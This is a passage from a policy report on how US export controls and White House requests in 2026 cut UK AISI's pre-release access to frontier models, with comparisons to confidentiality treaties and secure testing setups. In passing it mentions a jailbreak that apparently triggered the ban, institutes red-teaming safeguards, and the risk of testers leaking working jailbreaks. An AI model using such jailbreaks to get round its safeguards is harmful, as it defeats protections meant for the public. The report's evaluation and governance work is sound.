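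The order does not mention foreign institutes. If AISI is a "trusted partner", it must wait up to a month while American officials examine the model first. If it is not, the order makes no provision for its access. In the joint tests of 2024, the two institutes worked on unreleased models at about the same time. If a developer released its model as soon as the American review ended, AISI would have no time to test it before release.

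*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the order with the EU's approach. The EU's AI Office also has the power to examine models, but under a published law. The American threshold is classified, so a foreign institute cannot tell in advance which models it will have to wait for.

### The ban of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as the less widely available Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards, particularly against hacking. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a copy of the letter described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners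 living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The official reason was the risk that the models might reach foreign spies. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), drawing on a Reuters account of the letter, mentions the intelligence services of countries like China and Russia. The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and says other public models could do the same. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of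 Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

Officials had been worried about foreign access for some weeks. *Lawmakers demand answers*, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, reproduces a news report that they considered export controls after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic withdrew the company's access, and the government held off on the controls. None of these accounts includes an allegation that a foreign evaluator leaked anything.

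Other agencies also had no formal chance to object. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department normally take part in export licensing, and any of them might have pointed out that an allied government was testing the models.

### Trusted partners, and the end of the ban

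On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which Axios quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under export controls.

All the trusted partners were American, according to Chatham House. A British citizen working for a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while an American citizen working for AISI could not use it on AISI's behalf. Concern about foreign nationals as such hardly explains this difference. Commerce seems to have decided that a vetted American employer could control its foreign staff, and it could in principle have decided the same about a vetted foreign institute.

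OpenAI accepted similar limits without a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a developer that launched its new models on the same day to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling the government who they were. Chatham House identifies the developer as OpenAI.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. The company had also promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these models, though Axios found no details in the letter of 26 June. Commerce did not publish a rule on what would bring the controls back.

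Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identified that gap two weeks earlier. A government could restrict a model only when the model adds something that adversaries cannot already get elsewhere, or whenever it has a dangerous ability. The second policy would cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer noted that CAISI already measures such abilities, but no published standard connects its findings to a restriction. A foreign institute planning next year's tests needs to know which policy applies.

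A change to Anthropic's privacy policy during the ban could make another ban easier to impose. The updated policy allows the company to collect data on users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). In June the ban also cut off American customers, which gave the government a strong reason to end it quickly. A developer that could filter users by nationality would cut off only foreigners, and far fewer American companies would complain.

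### What British testers lost in June

AISI had finished its main work before the ban. Anthropic named it among the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before the launch. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before release and that both were now unavailable worldwide (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026). The government had also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on the risks, and AISI's access to the models let it do so earlier.

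AISI almost certainly lost access on 12 June, although neither the minister nor Anthropic said so directly. The letter covered every foreign person, AISI had no published exemption, and Anthropic had switched the models off. Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those affected. Unless AISI received an unannounced licence, it could not lawfully use Mythos 5 until 30 June at the earliest, so it would have been unable to check Anthropic's new safeguards while the company negotiated over them with Commerce.

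Britain's response was mostly diplomatic. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a *Telegraph* report that Downing Street had asked the White House for a British exemption. According to that report, a source close to Trump gave the request "zero chance". In the Lords, the minister said that the government was in touch with Washington and that American export decisions were not for a British minister to discuss. She also pointed to public investment in British AI, including £500 million for domestic companies.

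The EU had similar trouble. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026) reported that leaders at the G7 summit discussed a scheme to give selected allies access. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said in a parliamentary reply that it expected export controls and geopolitics to continue to shape access, and that it would spread its risk across several providers.

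One peer asked the minister to give AISI a legal power to delay the release of dangerous models in Britain. That power would put some pressure on a developer that wanted British customers, but it would not have restored AISI's access in June. Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking American law and keeping the model off the British market, and losing the British market would have done it much less harm. The EU could face the same conflict, because its AI Office can demand access to a model that Commerce has forbidden the developer to share.

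### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to do any of this. Most evaluators use a closed model through the developer's servers and never receive the weights. If this kind of access is not an export, the government cannot use export law to stop it.

Commerce's own past opinions are the best evidence against the ban. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. All three are still on the bureau's website. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had it.

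The regulations support the same conclusion. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that a release must reveal the technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, a user who might learn something about a model by questioning it has not received the model.

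The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer what makes a model valuable, then access starts to look like a release. Another theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some individual answers could be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a controlled item. Lutnick's letter, however, controlled the models, not particular answers.

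Some export lawyers find the ban less strange. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology. On this view, officials who think a jailbreak has made dangerous abilities available to foreigners should stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

Even on that view, the letter's legal grounds were odd. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a limited group of countries, yet Lutnick applied it worldwide, a breadth Mayer Brown considers unprecedented. The second ground, a provision of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies, allows interim controls but does not settle whether a prompt and its answer amount to an export.

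Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Congress has exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that the department went beyond the statute or the Constitution. The controls were lifted a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and its models were available again within three weeks, which will not encourage other developers to go to court.

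The dispute over whether hosted access is an export matters less to evaluators who see more than the hosted model. AISI has had inside access to some of OpenAI's safeguards, and researchers embedded in a company may see training code. Giving a foreigner source code or a technical description is a release in the ordinary sense, so Commerce would have a strong legal basis for requiring a licence. A court ruling that hosted access is not an export would protect the shallowest kind of testing, but Commerce could still restrict the deepest kind.

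### The September request and the October reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. AISI did not receive the model before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US government would now review frontier models.

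A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

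An administration official told *Politico* that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

There is a sensible argument for making AISI wait. A model that finds software flaws quickly helps whoever has it first, and each additional organisation that holds it increases the risk of theft. A few weeks' head start would let American agencies and companies patch their systems. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and AISI's tests of Mythos had already helped the British government to warn companies. The wait gives American defenders extra time partly by delaying British ones.

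The request had no legal force. The June order rules out compulsory approval in this area, and no export control on the new models was public. A developer that refused would still have remembered what happened to Anthropic in June. HSF Kramer had asked how voluntary the review process was after the ban. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order, because nobody has to state a legal basis for it.

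On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change a big win for Britain and reported that ministers were preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

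The interruption lasted 17 days counting from the *Politico* report, and nearly six weeks for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld since its release. Either way, AISI missed the period before the launch, when a tester's findings can most easily change what the developer does. The reported reversal came without published terms, so AISI does not know how long its access will last or what would end it again.

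### How well this protects secrets

This power prevents access far better than anything in the criminal law, and evaluators who have never seen a safeguard design cannot sell it. In June it took effect within hours. The government did not need to prove that any foreign tester was untrustworthy, persuade a British judge or find out who had signed which confidentiality agreement.

Export law does much less once an evaluator has the secret. On paper, it suits the British consultant who sells a safeguard design in London better than the Economic Espionage Act does. American jurisdiction follows the technology, so prosecutors would not need to prove an act on American soil or a buyer who profited. But the offence exists only if the design needed a licence when the consultant passed it on. Commerce has published no general control on frontier models, so it would have had to impose a licence requirement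 before the sale. Export law also would not cover secrets that are not technology, such as a launch date or a poor test score.

Extradition would be difficult too. Britain has extradited people for breaking American export law, including Christopher Tappin, a British businessman sent to Texas in 2012 over a plot to ship missile batteries from the United States to Iran. A judge there sentenced him to 33 months in prison. But those batteries were to leave the United States, whereas the consultant would be passing on American technology already in London. British export law mainly covers what leaves Britain, and does not generally apply to British technology moved from one foreign country to another. The consultant's conduct would therefore probably not count as a British crime under the mirror-image test.

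A denial order does not require extradition, and it could ruin a testing firm, since American suppliers would have to stop sending it controlled software, weights and documents. An individual consultant who had left the field could ignore the order. Whether it covered hosted models would depend on the same dispute about remote access, though few American developers would want to keep serving a firm on the list.

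The power is also indiscriminate. In June, officials learned of the flaw that alarmed them through an American company, but the letter shut out a foreign institute that had spent weeks looking for flaws of that kind. In September, the request applied to AISI because it was foreign, regardless of its record of keeping secrets. Such a rule gives foreign evaluators no credit for good security, so it gives them no extra reason to improve it.

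Restrictions on foreign access harm joint testing most, because it requires two institutes to have the same model at the same time. They also hurt the United States, because Britain's AISI is much better funded than the American CAISI and has its own private cyber challenges. The British government has less reason to share what it learns if it cannot rely on access to American models.

Commerce could instead license particular institutes. A licence for AISI might name the cleared staff and the building, forbid any transfer to other countries, and last for several model releases. It would give the developer a legal basis for sharing and the institute a defined set of duties. If an institute leaked, Commerce could withdraw its licence without shutting out the others. The department did something similar in June for American companies and their foreign employees.

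University of Surrey researchers, responding to the June ban, urged Britain to negotiate government-to-government guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. Washington would be unlikely to give such a guarantee unless it trusted Britain to protect what it received. The two governments already have treaties for that purpose, but these cover classified information, and most of what a developer shows an evaluator is not classified.

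## Agreements between governments to protect shared information

Before sharing a secret with another country, a government can obtain a promise that the receiving government will protect it under its own law and act against anyone who leaks it. The leaker's home state then handles the case, and it can search, arrest or dismiss people without extradition. Defence ministries, drug regulators, financial regulators and weapons inspectors have all used versions of this promise, some for decades.

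### Classified information

Governments that exchange classified material usually sign a general security agreement, also called a security-of-information agreement. Britain and the United States have had one since 1961. According to a US Department of Defense handbook, these agreements outline how each side will safeguard classified information that the other provides.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages American arms sales to other governments, publishes a *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement*. The text requires the recipient to protect shared material at least as strictly as its own secrets of the same level, and to use it only for the agreed purpose. The recipient may not release the material to a third country, or to a company that a third country's citizens control, without the sender's written consent.

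Some agreements apply this rule to individuals. The Dutch government's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990) requires the recipient to get written consent before passing material classified Confidential or above to any official or contractor who is a citizen of a third country. If the rules for US–UK AI testing included such a term, an Indian citizen working as a civil servant at AISI could not read a classified CAISI report without American permission, even with British clearance.

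People who see the shared material normally need a security clearance from their own government and a reason to see it. Outlook India's *Open Sesame?* lists the terms of an American military information agreement, which also require each side to report any actual or possible compromise and to allow visits by the other's security experts. The UK government's *EDIR-FA General Principles* (2009), written for defence cooperation, also provide for periodic inspections of the sites that hold the material.

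The system worked in the case of Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer who sold Russia secrets that included material from Canada's allies. Canada arrested him in 2012, and a Canadian court sentenced him to 20 years in prison the next year. None of the allies had to seek his extradition or prove that their own laws applied to him.

The system works less well when nobody can identify the leaker. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, the *New York Times* published photographs of evidence from the scene. British police blamed American officials and stopped sharing information about the investigation. They resumed about a day later, after receiving new assurances. No one is publicly known to have faced charges. Britain's only real sanction was to stop cooperating, which it could not sustain for long.

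A developer's secrets rarely qualify for this protection. Under the American executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and a leak would damage national security. An unreleased model belongs to its developer, so CAISI probably could not classify it to bring it under the 1961 agreement. CAISI could more plausibly classify its own report on the model's ability to help build a weapon, which would also protect any of the developer's technical details in the report.

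The same order presumes that leaking information from a foreign government harms national security, so American officials could readily classify AISI's private pathogen questions. However, fewer testers could then work with the questions.

### Drug regulators and trade secrets

The manufacturing methods that drug companies give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are the closest equivalent to a developer's unclassified secrets. The FDA works with foreign regulators who inspect the same companies, but American law forbids its staff to reveal trade secrets, and for years that ban covered disclosure to friendly regulators too. According to FDA Law Blog's *Another Brick in the Wall*, European regulators sent the FDA complete inspection reports and received redacted ones in return. The redacted reports were of little use in deciding whether to act against an American factory.

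Since Congress changed the law in 2012, section 379 of the *Food and Drugs* title of the U.S. Code has allowed the FDA to give trade secrets to a foreign government once the FDA has certified that the government has both the legal authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect them. No one below the FDA commissioner may make that decision. The foreign government must also promise in writing to protect the information from disclosure until the company permits it or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.

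Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations. It may share information about a factory inspection if the other government could lawfully have obtained it anyway and will use it only for civil regulation. It may also share trade secrets in connection with an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug may well cause serious harm or death. The law does not require the company's consent in either situation.

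Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, signed such a commitment in 2017. In the FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*, the MHRA certifies that it has the authority to protect the information and will not disclose it publicly without permission. If a court or Parliament demands the information, the MHRA will tell the FDA promptly and take legal steps to keep it from the public. It will also report any change in British law that weakens its promises. The FDA has a similar document for Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate.

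The MHRA's commitment creates no legal rights or obligations, and it does not require the agency to report leaks, vet staff or punish anyone. The stated consequence of disclosure is that it "could seriously jeopardize" further cooperation. The FDA therefore relies mainly on British law and on the MHRA's wish to keep receiving reports.

The *Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021* lets British authorities send information about medicines abroad under international arrangements, but limits the disclosure of commercially sensitive material. Section 40 of the Act makes it an offence for certain recipients to misuse medical device information that the authorities have shared with them. AISI has no comparable statute.

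The EU made a weaker promise to the FDA. Its medicines agency and the European Commission's health department said they could protect the FDA's information only as far as the EU's law on public access to documents allows. If someone requests the material, the two bodies will rely "in good faith" on any exception that applies. They may share trade secrets with a member state's regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA, and they must promptly tell the FDA when they do. The EU's AI Office would probably have to qualify its promises in the same way, because it is subject to the same access law.

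The FDA has separate rules for commercial information that is confidential but not a trade secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), the foreign agency must explain its legal authority in writing and promise to keep the information secret. The FDA must then have the company's consent or find that sharing would serve public health.

The regulations also cover visiting foreign scientists, who may see even trade secrets if a joint review requires it. The visitor signs a personal promise of secrecy and declares no disqualifying financial interest, and the FDA keeps physical control of the documents. CAISI could copy these rules for a British tester on secondment, whom the US Trade Secrets Act does not bind. The FDA's contractors are subject to the same legal restrictions and penalties as its employees, which the Trade Secrets Act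 alone does not ensure for most contractors.

Congress also protected information coming into the United States. The FDA may withhold certain drug information that a foreign agency supplied voluntarily on condition of secrecy, if the two governments have a written agreement. If the agreement sets no end date, the protection lasts 36 months. The FDA cannot use it to withhold information from Congress or to refuse a court order. The Commerce Department has no such power for test questions that AISI might lend to CAISI.

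No leak of trade secrets that the FDA shared under these commitments appears to be publicly known. But in late 2020 hackers broke into one recipient, the European Medicines Agency, and took documents about Covid-19 vaccines, some of which later appeared online. The commitments cover what officials disclose, so an AI institute holding working jailbreaks would also need to meet a standard for computer security.

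### Audit and securities regulators

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are based. It has inspected firms in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions, and in late 2025 it added cooperative arrangements with Lithuania and Cyprus.

Section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations and disciplinary proceedings*, lets the PCAOB share its files on an audit firm with a foreign regulator that oversees the same firm. The regulator must provide any confidentiality assurances the PCAOB requests and describe its information systems and its country's laws on access to information. Sharing the files does not end their confidential status in the PCAOB's hands. A developer would want a similar rule, so that nobody could argue that its model stopped being a trade secret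 once two institutes had seen it.

The PCAOB's 2017 protocol with Britain's Financial Reporting Council, published by the FRC, is more detailed than the medicines commitments. Each side must store shared files securely and tell the other if its safeguards or laws become weaker. Current and former staff must keep the information secret, even after the protocol ends. Practising auditors and people affiliated with audit firms may not see the files. An AI version of that rule would exclude anyone who still works for a rival developer, including some people on secondment.

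The protocol treats onward sharing less strictly. The PCAOB may pass British files to its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without the FRC's consent. It must request consent to share them with other recipients, and the FRC has ten days to reply. If the FRC objects, the PCAOB must consult further, but it may still send the files if it decides that American law requires this or that the law's purposes make it necessary. It should normally give five days' notice before doing so. The FRC may refuse a request that would undermine an audited company's commercial interests. The protocol gives neither side any legal right against the other.

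The best-known leak of PCAOB material happened within the United States. A former PCAOB employee who had joined the accounting firm KPMG, and others still at the board, told KPMG which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, and several people were convicted or pleaded guilty. Prosecutors later gave up the convictions after an appeals court held, in another case, that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the federal fraud laws.

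Institutes' test plans would be just as useful to an AI developer, which could train its model on the questions. The collapse of the KPMG convictions suggests that governments should not count on general fraud law to protect such plans.

Securities regulators share information about offences such as insider dealing under the International Organization of Securities Commissions' (IOSCO) *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), which is not legally binding and now has more than 120 signatories. Under its terms, a regulator may use the information it receives only for the purpose stated in its request or a closely related one. If it faces a legal demand for the information, it must notify the regulator that sent it before complying and claim any available exemption.

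Its main strength is the check on regulators before they join. Applicants answer a questionnaire and attach the laws that let them obtain, share and protect information. According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, teams of experts from other regulators examine the answers, usually over several months. An applicant whose laws fall short learns which provisions are at fault and can use that finding to ask its parliament for changes. The check covers a regulator's laws but not whether it keeps information secret in practice.

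IOSCO can also put pressure on members. Full membership requires signing the MMoU, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* (Flanagan, 2013) describes how IOSCO phased in penalties for members that had not signed, taking away their votes, their seats on policy committees and their right to nominate leaders. If a signatory later becomes unable or unwilling to keep its promises, the others can recommend a peer review, public notice, suspension or expulsion. There appears to be no public record of an expulsion for a leak.

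Under IOSCO's rules, a regulator may not refuse help because the conduct would be legal in its own country. This rule would be especially useful for AI because British courts refuse extradition on that ground. With such a rule, an American developer could benefit from British help in tracing a leak even where a British judge would not extradite the leaker.

### Chemical and nuclear inspectors

Weapons inspectors are in a similar position to foreign AI evaluators. They enter private factories in other countries and see industrial secrets, and the inspected state cannot easily punish them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which deals with this problem in a special annex.

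Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for information they need and may not record what they learn incidentally. The inspected country's government may point out equipment and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Every staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards, but the general duty not to disclose has no end date. The organisation must give a government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country.

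The OPCW's director-general must investigate promptly if a state alleges a breach of confidentiality or if there are sufficient signs of one. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. States must help "to the extent possible". But the OPCW has no prosecutors or courts, so punishment beyond dismissal depends on a state having a suitable criminal offence and choosing to prosecute. An expert group of the OPCW Preparatory Commission was discussing this problem in 1995, two years before the treaty took effect. Australia's law (Australian Government, 1994) has one section on secrecy and another that excludes Australian liability for the organisation's acts.

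The annex also excludes the OPCW's liability for leaks by its staff. Disputes that involve both a state and the organisation go to a Confidentiality Commission, to which the member states appointed 20 people, according to the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). A company whose secret is leaked cannot bring its own claim before the commission. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2019) sets out how the organisation handles alleged breaches.

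The 1998 United States law implementing the treaty allows American companies to sue their own government for certain wrongs that inspectors commit, and makes it national policy to recover the money from those responsible. A company can thus obtain compensation without suing an international organisation or finding an inspector abroad.

In 2019 internal documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Investigators concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors, who both disputed how the organisation had reached its findings, had failed to protect confidential information. They had already left, so the OPCW could no longer dismiss them, and no state is publicly known to have prosecuted either. AI evaluators who think an institute has suppressed a finding could also have to choose between keeping it secret and disclosing it, so a secrecy agreement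 needs a safe way for them to report it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has similar rules. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and they sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) discusses the IAEA's system alongside the chemical weapons treaty, which was then under negotiation. The IAEA too can discipline staff and waive their immunity, but only states can prosecute them.

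States can also object to particular inspectors. In 2010 Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, accusing them of making a false report and disclosing it early. The IAEA stood by the report. An inspected party can therefore use an accusation of leaking to remove an inspector whose findings it dislikes. A developer with a veto over named evaluators could do the same, so it should have to give reasons for any veto, and the institute should be able to send a replacement.

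Inspectors may also pass information to their own governments. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission that was disarming Iraq, to gather information for its own purposes. UNSCOM had relied heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid, whereas its successor employed its own staff. Institutes that exchange testers face the same problem, because a seconded tester still answers to an employer at home.

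### Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of other countries where necessary. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees an adequate level of protection.

The article does not define "adequate", but EU audit law offers a precedent. The UK government (2010) explained that member states could normally send audit files outside Europe only after the Commission had found the foreign regulator's confidentiality rules adequate. The Commission made such a finding for the United States, and the 2017 audit protocol was to apply only while that finding remained in force. With a similar decision on CAISI, developers would know that somebody had checked American law before the AI Office sent their files there.

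CAISI and AISI might not qualify as "regulatory authorities", because neither regulates anyone. The Commission could read the term broadly enough to include government testing bodies, but a developer that opposed a transfer could reasonably argue against that reading. Singapore's institute would be even harder to include because it is based at a university.

No arrangement under Article 78(5) appears to be public as of December 2026. The closest equivalent is an administrative arrangement on AI safety that the EU and Singapore made in November 2024. It covers information exchange and joint testing, but public descriptions do not mention developers' confidential files. The AI Office has been able to join the Network's exercises without an Article 78(5) arrangement because the models in its part of the tests were open.

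### Five clauses for a US–UK agreement

An agreement fuller than the 2024 MoU could borrow from the fields above, whose protections differ considerably.

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Check on the recipient | Response to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security agreement | Usually | Clearances and visits by the sender's experts | The recipient investigates; the sender may stop sharing |
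| FDA commitment | No | The FDA certifies the foreign regulator | The FDA may stop sharing |
| Audit protocol | No | Each side describes its laws and systems | Either side may end the protocol |
| IOSCO memorandum | No | Other regulators examine the applicant's laws | Peer review, suspension or expulsion |
| Chemical weapons annex | Yes | States receive notice of who will see their secrets | Discipline, and prosecution if a state agrees |

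In plain words, the agreement would need these five clauses:

1. Each institute will use the other's confidential material only to test AI models and reduce the dangers it finds. It will not use the material in trade talks, to help its own country's companies or to gather intelligence.
2. Each institute will show the material only to named people who need it, have passed agreed checks and have signed a promise of secrecy that continues after they leave. The supplier will see the list of names 30 days in advance and may object to anyone on it, giving reasons.
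3. Neither institute will pass the material to another agency, company or country without written consent from the supplier, and from the developer if the secret is the developer's. If a court, a legislature or a member of the public demands the material, the institute will warn the supplier and use every lawful ground to refuse.
4. Each institute will report a suspected leak within 24 hours, investigate it and share the result. Each government will make deliberate leaking a crime for current and former staff, contractors and visitors, wherever they are, with an exception for protected reports of wrongdoing.
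5. After a leak, the supplier may stop sharing at once, and the government responsible will compensate the secret's owner up to an agreed limit. If the agreement ends, each institute will return or delete what it holds, and the duty of secrecy will continue.

The American government would probably resist the limits on use and onward sharing, because CAISI also serves national interests and has shown test transcripts to other agencies. The audit protocol's exception for the SEC suggests a compromise. The agreement could name the few agencies in each country that may see the material and apply the same limits to them.

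Thirty days' notice would be too slow if AISI had only a few weeks with a model before release. The two institutes could approve a standing list of testers once a year and add people when necessary. The OPCW does something similar, since its notice proposing an inspector's appointment also counts as notice of the inspector's clearance.

An agreement alone would not give CAISI the power to share a developer's secrets. The US Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosure unless the law authorises it, and in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the necessary power. The FDA needed an Act of Congress to share trade secrets freely with foreign regulators. Until Congress passes a similar Act for CAISI, it would need each developer's written consent.

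Getting consent would be quicker than passing a new law, and most developers would probably give it for routine tests. But relying on consent would let a developer stop AISI from learning about an embarrassing weakness. Congress could copy the FDA's exception for drugs that may kill people and let CAISI warn a certified partner about a dangerous model without the developer's consent. Developers would reasonably worry about how broadly officials would interpret "dangerous", so the law should require a senior official to approve each disclosure.

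Britain would have to legislate too, because the Official Secrets Act probably does not cover foreign testers who leave AISI and leak from their home countries. Parliament could create an offence that applies to former staff abroad, with a maximum sentence long enough to permit extradition. The same Act could give AISI a statutory basis.

A promise of compensation would be the hardest to obtain. None of the regulators' agreements includes it, and the OPCW excludes it. Finance ministries will not want to insure the secrets of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and an institute facing unlimited liability might refuse the most sensitive material. Even compensation capped at a modest amount would give each government a financial reason to pay for good security, and the American law on chemical inspectors is a precedent for paying compensation with public money.

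An informal promise between the two countries may be enough for sharing test scores. AISI shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a short MoU, with no known leak. Such a promise is a weak basis for sharing unpatched flaws, though, because one leak could harm the public. Most of the regulators' agreements are not binding either, but those regulators, unlike AISI, have their own secrecy statutes to rely on.

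Even a complete agreement would not guarantee access. The FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments* explains that the agency needs a commitment before it shares non-public information, but the commitment never obliges it to share. AISI could have held a Commerce Department certificate in September 2026 and still had no right to see Mythos 5.1. But White House officials who feared that the model might leak from London would have had to explain why they disagreed with their own government's finding that AISI could keep information confidential.

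## Test arrangements that give foreign evaluators less to leak

An agreement between governments mostly holds people accountable after a leak. Institutes can also arrange a joint test so that each tester has less sensitive material to leak. Meta took few such precautions in 2023, when it sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

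Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite that leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study of how much risk each kind of access carries. They consulted 39 experts, had funding from Google and considered only private evaluators. They rated altering a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. They rated sending the model questions among the least dangerous overall, but high for helping people get round safeguards. They call these ratings indicative. None of the arrangements below removes the risk completely.

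In the table, "raw results" means the model's full answers and the logs of the test.

| Arrangement | Who sees the model | Who sees the private questions | Who sees the raw results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests through the developer's service | The developer holds it; each institute can use it | The institute that wrote them, and the developer if it keeps logs | The institute that ran the test, and the developer if it keeps logs |
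| Testing on the developer's premises | Visiting testers, as deeply as the developer allows | The testers, and usually the developer | The testers and the developer, which controls what leaves the building |
| Sealed computing environment | The developer | The institute that wrote them | Only the people both sides agreed on |
| Rehearsal on an open model | Everyone sees the open model; only institutes with access use the secret one | Everyone sees the practice questions; each institute keeps its private ones | Everyone sees the rehearsal's; each institute keeps the rest |

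### Separate tests through the developer's service

The developer can keep the model on its own servers and give each country's institute an account. Each institute sends its own questions, scores the answers and tells its partner what it found. The testers never hold the weights, and the partner need not see the questions. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in roughly this way.

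The developer, however, may see the test questions, because they all pass through its servers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) asked for guarantees that developers would not log the institute's tests. Google says that such promises have long kept outside testers' questions confidential, but an institute cannot easily check that a company has kept no copy, so it could hardly rely on a promise when sending classified questions.

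Testers can still leak working jailbreaks, unpublished scores and their own logins. AISI limits the damage by dividing staff into groups with lists of named members and giving code names to each main AI company and pre-release test. A colleague outside the group may therefore not know which model is being tested.

Hosted testing can go quite deep if the developer cooperates. AISI wants versions of the model that refuse nothing, the ability to switch off safeguards, and regular technical discussions with the company's staff. Burges Salmon attributes AISI's discovery of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards to comprehensive access, live signals from OpenAI's filters, and sustained contact. But deeper access and closer contact also give testers more to leak, so hosted testing protects secrets best when it is shallow.

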